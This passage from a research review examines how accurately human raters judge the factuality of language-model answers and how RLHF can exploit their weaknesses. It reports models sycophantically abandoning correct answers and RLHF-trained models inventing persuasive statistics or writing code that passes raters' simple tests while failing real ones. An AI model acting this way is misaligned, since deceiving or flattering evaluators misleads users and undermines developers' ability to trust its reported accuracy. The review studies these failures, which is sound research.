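Disputes over "not enough information" fit neither approach well. Two raters may understand the claim and the evidence the same way and disagree only about how strong the evidence must be. A stricter rule will make their labels match, but another project could reasonably choose a different rule and get a different score for the same model.

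It's not always obvious which kind of disagreement a project has. Metropolitansky and Larson asked raters to mark the labels they were unsure of. Alpha was 0.68 for the 56% of claims that nobody had marked and 0.38 for the rest. They cite a similar gap in AmbiFC, where alpha was 0.55 for high-certainty claims and 0.21 for low-certainty ones. Asking for these marks is a cheap way to find claims that raters are likely to disagree on, but a rater may be unsure because a claim is ambiguous or because it is hard to check.

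When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disputed claims, they found both annotation errors and reasonable differences in interpretation. They suggest that future projects publish how many raters chose each label alongside the final label, for example that three of five chose "supported". These counts don't show why raters disagreed, but the raters in their study also had to quote the evidence for most labels and could add comments, so a researcher can see whether a rater overlooked a sentence or two raters understood it differently.

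Another option is to give ambiguity its own label. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists marked summary sentences that were too ambiguous to evaluate and described the problem in each. Two experts then reviewed the linguists' responses and chose the final labels. These have a kappa of about 0.73, which suggests that people can identify ambiguity fairly consistently, at least with this much expert help.

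### Agreement is not accuracy

Raters can agree and still be wrong. Suppose two raters each correctly label 80% of claims as true or false. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the claims. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on all of them, even though 20% of their labels are wrong.

How often two raters disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. If they differ on 8% of claims, and each claim has one right label, at least one of them is wrong on each of those claims, so their average error rate is at least 4%. It could be much higher, because both may be wrong on claims where they agree.

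Raters are likely to make the same mistake when they believe the same misconception or miss the same evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson used one researcher's label instead of a majority label for 19% of their claims. In some cases, there was no majority or the evidence was in an article the freelancers did not have. In others, the researchers decided that the freelancers had misread the instructions or overlooked evidence. These corrections depend on that one researcher having read the evidence properly.

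Instructions can also produce agreement on a poor result. Kraus and Kroll recount a UCLA study that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting raters to agree, and they succeeded. But the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, and few viewers would accept that.

Chiang and Lee found a similar problem in fact-checking. Llama wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that matched no real person, because it combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of an American football coach of the same name. Min and colleagues' method counts a fact as supported if any Wikipedia page supports it, so careful raters would approve both dates and give the biography a perfect score.

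Chiang and Lee measured the effect by having raters score the same paragraphs under both sets of instructions. When any page could support a fact, raters approved 94.8% of Llama's facts and 91.9% of Tulu's. When all the facts about one person had to match that person's page, Llama fell to 78.4% and Tulu to 83.2%, which reversed their order. Better agreement under the looser instructions would not have revealed the problem, because raters who followed those instructions perfectly would still have approved the false biographies.

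## How often raters are right when the answer is known

Raters may agree on a wrong answer, so some researchers measure accuracy directly by comparing raters' labels with established ones. One method is to hide items with known answers among the ordinary ones and score raters only on the hidden items. The other is to recheck the labels people gave an existing dataset, this time more carefully, and count the mistakes.

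Both methods need gold labels, which researchers can get by altering a true sentence so that it becomes false, picking a sentence that its cited source plainly confirms, or having experts study a disputed item until they settle it.

### Specialists checking research reports

Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check AI-written research reports and hid items with known answers in their work. Each specialist proposed six research questions in a field where they had published as first author, such as public health, education or control theory. Three AI systems wrote reports on these questions, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 621 claims from 15 reports, which implies only five specialists at three reports each. Each claim was a whole sentence and counted as supported only if every part of it was supported.

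Of the 621 claims, 143 were known-answer items. Huang and colleagues had planted an error in 120 of these, modelled on mistakes that AI systems had made in a pilot. In one sentence they swapped the author names on two studies of antibiotic resistance in soil. In another they changed the share of soil bacteria with a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In a sentence about language learners, they turned persistence from one of several factors linked to listening scores into the main factor. The other 23 items were narrow statements that the cited source confirmed. Gold labels for the planted errors take little work, because the researchers only have to confirm that their own change made the sentence wrong.

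Working alone, the specialists labeled 87 of the 143 items correctly (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence in their labels. Someone who called every item unsupported would have scored 84%, so the specialists accepted too many items as supported. They missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors (28% to 47%), depending on how many of the 23 true sentences they labeled correctly.

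The 60.8% doesn't measure how often ordinary labels are right, because errors made up 84% of the hidden items but, going by the final labels, only 27% of the other claims. If the specialists accepted every true sentence and caught 53% of the errors, which fits their score, they would be right about 87% of the time on claims with 27% errors. But they could have got the same score by rejecting half of the true sentences and catching 63% of the errors, which would make their accuracy on ordinary claims about 53%. Separate results for true and false items would show which is closer. For the same reason, the figure can't be compared directly with the 75.1% accuracy of Prolific raters in a Google DeepMind study, which used different items.

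The sample is also small. Even if the 143 items were independent, the specialists' true accuracy on such items could plausibly be between 53% and 69%. The range is wider after accounting for how few specialists did the work.

### Auditing a machine's verdicts

Huang and colleagues then used an automated checker to label all the claims and give evidence for its labels. Where the checker disagreed with the dataset's current label, a specialist compared the reasons for both and accepted the new label only if the checker's evidence was stronger. The researchers put the accepted changes into a new version of the dataset before scoring the checker against it. They call this procedure Audit-then-Score.

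The same specialists reviewed the same claims in three rounds, with a better checker each time. The first round used SmolAgents, a general-purpose search agent, running on GPT-4.1. The second and third used the researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, which queries whole documents instead of matching short extracts, first on GPT-4.1 and then on GPT-5. The specialists did not know how good each checker was, and the instructions warned them that both its labels and their own contained mistakes.

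| Round | Specialists' task | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Known-answer items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Label claims alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | Audit SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | Audit DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | Audit DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Each round took less expert time than the one before, partly because there were fewer disagreements and partly because each disagreement took less time. In the last two rounds, a claim took about 30% as long as in the first pass. All three audits together used 34.5% of the expert time. The checker adds an estimated $1.16 per claim for DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1, which is small compared with the cost of a specialist's time.

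The specialists corrected a wrong label on 32 of the hidden items (22.4%) after seeing the checker's evidence. On 19 items (13.3%), they kept a right label although the checker's advice was wrong. They gave up a right label because of the checker's wrong advice on four items (2.8%), and kept a wrong label on eight although the checker was right. These counts come from a breakdown of the hidden items whose totals match the first audit.

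In the same breakdown, the checker alone was right on 104 of the 143 items (72.7%). The specialists' audited labels were right on 80.4%, more than if they had accepted everything the checker proposed. This is the study's best evidence that the specialists contributed something beyond the checker's output.

The procedure missed errors that the specialist and the checker shared, because the specialists examined only disagreements. Both were wrong on 16 items, and none of those labels changed. Such an error stays in the dataset until a later checker gives a different label.

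A project can save money by auditing fewer disagreements, though it loses some accuracy. Huang and colleagues replayed the recorded decisions as if the specialists had seen only a random sample of the disagreements in each round. Accuracy after three rounds was 89.5% with three quarters of the disagreements audited, almost as high as with all of them, and 76.2% with one quarter audited.

### Repeated looks and planted errors

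By the final round, the specialists had made four passes through the same reports and knew the literature better, which Huang and colleagues give as one reason the later rounds went faster. This familiarity may also have made the labels more accurate. No comparison group rechecked the claims without a machine, so the study can't separate the effect of the checker's evidence from the effect of a second look. It also can't show how much of the later improvement came from better checkers, because the specialists were gaining experience at the same time.

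Some evidence suggests that a second look helps by itself. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, two of the researchers judged 222 disputed examples separately, without seeing any machine labels, and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. Their raw agreement rose from 75.7% to 93.2%. In 69.3% of the changes, the label went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", generally because one of them had found a problem the other had missed. Agreement naturally rises after a discussion, but the direction of the changes suggests the researchers were also catching real oversights.

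Another difficulty is that the planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes. Anyone who opens the two soil studies can see that their authors have been swapped. One natural error took more work to find. A report said that positive emotions went with greater engagement among language students and that negative ones reduced participation, but the study behind it had not separated the two. A checker or rater had to understand the study's method to notice this. Planted errors can also be harder to spot, because they change only a few words of a plausible sentence, while some natural errors are crude, such as a finding with no identifiable source.

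The specialists also encountered far more errors than they would in ordinary work. About 40% of the claims in the test set were unsupported, counting both planted and natural errors, and the specialists knew that there was a hidden test. A rater checking a model that is wrong 1% of the time has less reason to be suspicious and may well miss a larger share of the errors.

About a month later, Huang and colleagues showed the specialists the hidden items and explained how they had made them. The specialists agreed with 99.3% of the gold labels. This is a weaker test than a blind check because the specialists had been told the answers, but such high agreement makes it unlikely that many of the labels were plainly wrong.

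### Crowd workers on simpler tasks

Research reports are unusually hard to check, but in *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) gave crowd workers a task that needed no search or special knowledge. The workers read a hotel's description and a short advertising line that a language model had written from it, then marked anything in the line that was incorrect, misleading or missing from the description. This tests whether the description supports the line, not whether the line is true of the hotel.

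The researchers recruited 124 native English speakers on Prolific with approval rates above 90%, ran three pilots, and paid £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour for passing two attention checks. These checks were known-answer items with errors so obvious that anyone who read them should notice. In one, a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Despite these precautions, only 24% of the workers passed. Two of the language models they tested, Gemma3 and o3-mini, also passed.

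The ordinary ratings were also poor. Two workers judged each of the 496 pairs of description and line, and they seldom marked the same words. Specialists from the hotel search company trivago then reviewed 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. The problem was worse for longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail marked it as unsupported, even though the instructions encouraged them to use their browser's search function. The specialists reviewed only what the workers had marked, so the number of errors the workers missed is unknown.

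The ratings cost nearly £800 including the pilots, and the researchers concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long texts and potentially subjective judgements. That conclusion may be too broad, because results varied even for hotel texts. In an earlier dataset, 30 raters put each advertising line into one of four categories, and 19 to 22 of the 30 judgements remained after the researchers removed everyone who had failed an attention check. That pass rate of roughly two thirds is far higher than the 24% in the later study, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the earlier raters faced one check instead of two and did not have to mark individual words.

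In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Mechanical Turk workers compared statements with a provided text and made the opposite mistake, calling too many statements consistent with it. The researchers read every submission and rejected 49.2% of them, mostly because the required explanation was meaningless or copied. Even among the accepted labels, raw agreement was only 60.5%, with a kappa of 0.07. By majority vote, the workers called 75.8% of the statements consistent, although the original labels put that share well below half. When all three workers called a statement consistent, both the original and the corrected labels marked it inconsistent 37.9% of the time.

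These workers had little screening and no training, and those who completed more examples did better. But stricter selection isn't always enough. The researchers also examined SummEval, a set of summaries that crowd workers and experts had scored from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and consistency with the source. The crowd workers each had at least 10,000 approved tasks and agreed with each other nearly as well as the experts did (an alpha of 0.50 against 0.58), but their scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores.

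### Checking published labels again

Datasets that researchers treat as reliable also contain errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* used several language models to label 160 examples from each of four datasets of factual consistency. The models disagreed with the published labels on 17.5% to 39.4% of the examples, depending on the dataset. Two experts from the research team examined the disputed examples and sided with the models in a little under half of them. When the models disagreed with more than 95% confidence, the published label was wrong over two thirds of the time.

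| Dataset | Task | Published labels found wrong | Agreement reported by its creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 21.2% | Alpha 0.70 |
| MNBM | Summaries | 16.9% | Kappa 0.70 |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia | 8.1% | Kappa 0.71 |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 6.2% | 94.7% raw agreement |

The original raters agreed with each other about equally well on BEGIN and VitaminC, but BEGIN had more than twice as many wrong labels. One BEGIN example describes Hillary Clinton as the 2016 Democratic nominee, as the source text does, but its published label was "inconsistent".

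Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83% and moved a smaller model, trained on the uncorrected labels, from second place to eighth out of nine. But the method favours the models that helped to find the errors. A published label changed only if these models' combined prediction contradicted it, so every correction counted in favour of that prediction. Errors that the models shared with the original raters stayed in the data and counted as right answers.

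*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 cases where models and human raters had classified an argument differently, and found that the raters were wrong in many of them. Correcting these errors would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but the study does not claim that figure because it did not check for errors in cases where models and raters agreed. The error rates in the table are probably too low for the same reason.

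Rechecks that go beyond disagreements also find many errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), a language model proposed as many possible errors as it could in summaries from DeFacto, a published dataset, and human reviewers decided which were real. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries originally labelled consistent, 128 contained an inconsistency. Two people independently labelled 150 of the examples, with 88% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.73. The reviewers relied on the model's suggestions, so they could have missed errors it didn't propose.

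Datasets labelled by people with relevant skills have similar problems. Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval on 200 claims from *Factcheck-Bench*, which Wang and colleagues' in-house raters had labelled, and it disagreed with 36 of the labels. Huang and colleagues judged that 32 of these disagreements probably came from the labels or the wording of the claims. For example, the raters had accepted the claim that Lawson was established in 1975, which is right for the Japanese convenience-store company, but the brand goes back to an American dairy shop from 1939.

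In ExpertQA, experts labelled answers to questions from their own fields. New experts judged 30 sentences on which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with those labels, without seeing either verdict, and sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28. However, they could use search engines and language models, which may have led them to the same sources and mistakes as DeepFact-Eval. ExpertQA also gives no reasons for individual labels, so it is often impossible to tell whether the first expert made a mistake or understood the sentence differently.

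### Short questions with one answer

Raters do much better when a question is short and has one clear answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI designed around such questions. One rater wrote a question and an answer with a link to a source, and a second rater answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. This left 4,326 questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010.

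A third rater then answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 94.4% of the answers correct. Wei and colleagues examined the other 56. The grader had made a mistake on 15. The rater had given an incomplete answer to seven and contradicted their own source on six. The remaining 28 involved faults in the questions or reference answers. One question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, but it was shown there in both 2014 and 2015. For another, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

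The third rater made 13 clear mistakes on 1,000 questions, while the specialists mislabeled 56 of 143 items. Much of the difference arises because OpenAI had already removed every question on which the first two raters disagreed. A developer checking a model's ordinary answers can't discard the claims that raters find difficult.

Wei and colleagues estimate the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. This estimate misses any error that all three raters made, for example by relying on the same mistaken page. Wikipedia was a source for about four fifths of the questions, so the raters may often have read the same article.

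Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, mostly for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Many questions shared a source or were nearly identical. 119 of them asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, which Haas and colleagues blame on poor incentives for the raters. They also removed questions whose sources restricted use by AI companies, and balanced the topics and types of answer.

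Haas and colleagues then compared sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and removed 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources gave conflicting answers. The 12% cannot be taken as SimpleQA's error rate, because in earlier steps they had preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong, which are likely to include questions with wrong reference answers. If all 145 removals were justified, at least 3.4% of the original 4,326 questions were faulty, slightly more than OpenAI's estimate. Any faulty questions removed earlier would raise that figure.

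Some reference answers were too strict. SimpleQA gives the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 as 8,282, so a model that answered 8,333 got no credit. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to such answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0% to 56.5% when they removed 145 questions, and to 58.4% when they added the ranges.

Haas and colleagues did this work themselves, with help from language models that could search the web. They report that models with search tools now answer almost all of the 1,000 questions correctly, which suggests few of the remaining reference answers conflict with what is easy to find online. But this is not an independent check, because they had also used such models to help decide which questions to remove.

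## How style and training on human approval mislead raters

Known-answer items show how often raters are wrong, but not what misled them. To find the cause, researchers change how an answer sounds, or how they train the model that writes it, and check whether raters' judgments of its truth change too. Ideally the facts would stay the same, but a model told to sound confident also writes different sentences, some of which may be false, so researchers need a second, more careful count of the errors. If raters report fewer errors in the confident answers but the careful count doesn't fall, the tone has probably misled them.

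### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For most answers, the model was given a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, sound cautious and unsure, use simple words, or use technical language. Crowd workers from Prolific marked 1,500 answers for factual errors and several other faults. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error.

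| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported far too few errors in every style, but the shortfall varied greatly with tone. They reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive answers and at more than half of it in hesitant ones. They also considered the hesitant answers the least accurate, although the researchers found the fewest errors in them. Hosking and colleagues noticed that hesitant answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer statements that could be wrong. The models also refused far more requests when told to sound unsure, and the table excludes refusals.

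The crowd's error rate was about the same for simple and complex answers, although Hosking and colleagues had expected complex language to impress raters too.

The researchers' samples are so small that the true error rates may not differ at all. Their percentages correspond to about 14 errors in 57 assertive answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and six in 48 hesitant ones. The crowd's rates for assertive and ordinary answers differ by only about six answers out of nearly 300, which could also be due to chance, but the contrast between assertive and hesitant answers is harder to attribute to chance. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing.

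Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different request, and the raters scored it below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first, which then affects how they judge individual faults. Raters also tended to give more assertive answers higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two ratings. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because raters may also find good answers more assertive.

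### Citations and length

A citation is a sign of accuracy only if the cited page supports the claim, and a rater has to open the page to find out. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied about 12,000 votes from a website where users ask their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and pick the one they prefer. They estimated how strongly various features of an answer went with winning votes. For a single feature, with the answers otherwise equal, the formula is:

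probability that answer A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

Here d is how far answer A exceeds answer B on the feature, on a normalised scale, and β is how strongly the feature is associated with winning. If β is zero, the feature makes no difference and each answer wins half the time. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so an answer one unit ahead on that scale would win about 55% of the time.

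For 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. They estimated β at 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Either value would raise a response's chance of winning to about 57%, so users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

Miroyan and colleagues describe the result as a correlation, and they did not add or remove citations to test it. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways, such as covering more of the question. Users were also voting for the answer they preferred, and only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact. The result shows that such votes are a poor check on citations, but not that users believed the unsupported claims.

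The pattern does not hold on a similar site for questions about scientific literature, described in *SciArena* (2025). Supporting citations were also associated with winning there (β = 0.155), but irrelevant ones were associated with losing. People who ask such questions may be better at recognising an irrelevant paper. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reanalysed SciArena's votes and found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. Answers with more varied citations did slightly better.

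Longer answers won more often on Search Arena (β = 0.334), but the effect was weaker for questions that asked for a simple fact (β = 0.156). It was similarly weak on SciArena (β = 0.141). Length therefore seems to matter less when users want a particular fact or ask about research, although these figures don't measure whether the longer answers were more accurate.

### Answers that agree with the user

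Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in this way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports it in five AI assistants. When a user questioned a correct answer, for example, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

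To see whether human feedback encourages this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from preference data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then used these comparisons to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability that a rater preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer answers that GPT-4 judged more truthful, though this part of the study did not separately fact-check them.

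Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

The crowd workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to favor answers that agreed with them. The test therefore shows that a well-written falsehood can persuade an outsider who can't look anything up. Someone who already believes the misconception might choose the answer that agrees with it more often, but the experiment didn't test this.

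Newer evidence suggests that preference data encourages agreement less uniformly than this might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest when the user was right and agreeing was therefore accurate.

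### How training rewards persuasion

These effects are mostly modest when a rater compares two answers, but training can make them matter more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first collects ratings from people. Having people rate every answer during training would be too expensive, so the developer builds a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

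Raters' preference for confident or agreeable answers can pass through each of these steps. Raters who don't have time to check a claim judge it partly by how it sounds, and the reward model learns to give confident or agreeable answers high scores. Training then rewards the language model for sounding right as well as for being right. People who rate the new answers may well favor the same features again, which would raise the ratings even if the answers are no more accurate.

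Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones:

approval before training = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 70% of them:

approval after training = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%

The model is still right only half the time, but a developer who sees only the approval rate can't know that. Approval would also have reached 80% if the model's accuracy had risen to 83% and the raters had been as hard to fool as before.

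Training can also improve accuracy, because the raters in this example always approve correct answers more often than wrong ones, so accuracy earns a higher reward. Whether it does depends partly on whether the model has the information to answer correctly, since a model without it can only improve how its guesses sound.

Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects on sycophancy from the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. During that training, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But some kinds of sycophancy decreased when the researchers had an earlier model write several answers and kept the one with the highest predicted rating. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before this stage of training began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

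They also instructed a model to agree with the user, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and let the reward model choose the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. The reward model therefore favoured truthful answers somewhat, but far less than it could have.

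Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human approval makes models more assertive. Answers from Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than answers of the same rated quality from Command, which learned from human preferences in a different way. The two models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command.

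### Testing a model before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and articles or to solve programming problems. Human raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task from each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

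The 35 raters for the reading task were experienced readers from the freelance site Upwork. They saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write tests for it. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

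Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from preference judgements on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

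Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, but raters approved more answers and made more mistakes. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
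| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

It is possible to work out how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approved answers are either right or wrong, and a rater's mistakes are either approved wrong answers or rejected right ones. It follows that:

approval rate + error rate = accuracy + 2 × share of all answers that are wrong but approved

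If accuracy had stayed the same, the share of programs that were wrong but approved would have risen by (14.3 + 14.4) / 2 ≈ 14.4 percentage points, which accounts for all of the extra approval. For the reading model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences, wrong answers account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. In the first setting, they account for 10.8 points, more than the total rise, so the raters must also have rejected more correct answers. Their error rate there ended above the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

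Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' tests. One faulty program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

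Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible raters could not have produced the whole effect. Raters also put at least as much effort into evaluating these answers. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

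### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. But after examining the code, they concluded that the experiment provides little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

Chandna and colleagues mainly object that the reading model could hardly have learned to be accurate. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could score only how plausible the argument sounded. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or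 B, for about 98% of the questions.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a few other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that access to the passage accounts for much of the improvement. But the original pattern of higher predicted ratings and lower accuracy did not return, so the other changes must have mattered too.

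The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs that were harder for raters to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, and they doubt that these limits explain most of its effect.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the discussion forum LessWrong. They argue that shortened inputs are common in training software. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because real raters with little time can't check every answer against a long text.

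That is a reasonable way to study raters who don't read the evidence, but it tests an unfavourable case. The critique doesn't overturn Wen and colleagues' finding that raters approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. It does weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect, particularly when the model and the reward model are both given the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters, so their rerun can't show whether people would have judged the more accurate model's remaining errors correctly.

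### Time limits and newer models

Three minutes is too short to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, which is roughly 3,750 words and would take about a quarter of an hour at an ordinary pace. The time limit can't by itself explain why raters did worse after the model's training, because it was the same for both versions of the model. But raters who could read the whole passage might have caught many of the invented arguments. The people who set the correct answers had no time limit, which shows that careful readers can answer such questions. Wen and colleagues did not try longer limits, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

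Companies also use ratings from people who spend even less time. Wen and colleagues point out that much crowd feedback comes from anonymous, untrained users who may spend only a minute on a comparison. But more time doesn't guarantee accuracy. Huang and colleagues' specialists could spend hours on a hard claim and still missed many planted errors.

The experiments that tested truth directly also used models that are now old. Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023, and Wen and colleagues used models with only about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The Search Arena votes from 2025 suggest that length and citations still influence people's preferences between newer models, but they don't show how often those people accept false claims. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice, and the older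 experiments can't show which change matters more.

### Asking raters to check facts

Raters might do better if developers asked them about truth instead of preference, and Hosking and colleagues found some support for this. In their first experiment, factual errors had only a small effect on raters' overall scores, while refusals to answer had the largest. When other raters looked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their overall scores reflected almost every type of error more closely.

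But the crowd workers who missed most of the errors in assertive answers had also been told to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of fault in both answers, so few can have searched for every claim.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested raters who gave only a preference. GPT-4o-mini wrote two long factual answers to each question, and the researchers added errors to one of them. Three people then judged which answer was better. They favoured the answer without added errors in about 63% of judgements (76.8% excluding ties) and the one with added errors in about 19%. The remaining 18% or so were ties. The researchers suggest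 that raters fall back on writing style when there are many facts to check, but they did not vary the style to test this.

These results can't show how much a request to check facts helps, because the two groups judged different answers and gave different kinds of verdict. A fair test would have both groups judge the same answers in the same amount of time. A third group, with more time or with some of the aids researchers have tried for catching errors, would show whether the instructions or the working conditions matter more.

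## Crowds compared with professional fact-checkers

A developer who can't make each rater more careful can still hire more raters and combine their verdicts. Researchers have tested whether such a crowd can match trained fact-checkers, but mostly on news articles and political statements, not on model answers. Their findings on how much combining verdicts helps, and how shared mistakes limit it, apply to any material, but their accuracy figures are harder to apply to model answers. News raters usually judge a whole article and may get a hint about its accuracy from the publisher's name, while raters of model answers often judge separate claims that have no publisher. News stories are also more likely to touch on the rater's politics.

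### What a majority vote adds

Suppose five raters each label a claim as true or false, each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

0.75⁵ + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² ≈ 0.896

The vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which removes more than half of the individual errors. Google DeepMind's Prolific raters were right 75.1% of the time individually, but their majority vote was right only 80.6% of the time, with about 5.5 ratings per item. Voting removed less than a quarter of their errors.

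Hard items explain part of such a gap. If raters know the answer to half of the items and guess on the other half, each is right 75% of the time. A majority of five guesses is no more accurate than one guess, so a majority vote of five raters is also right 75% of the time.

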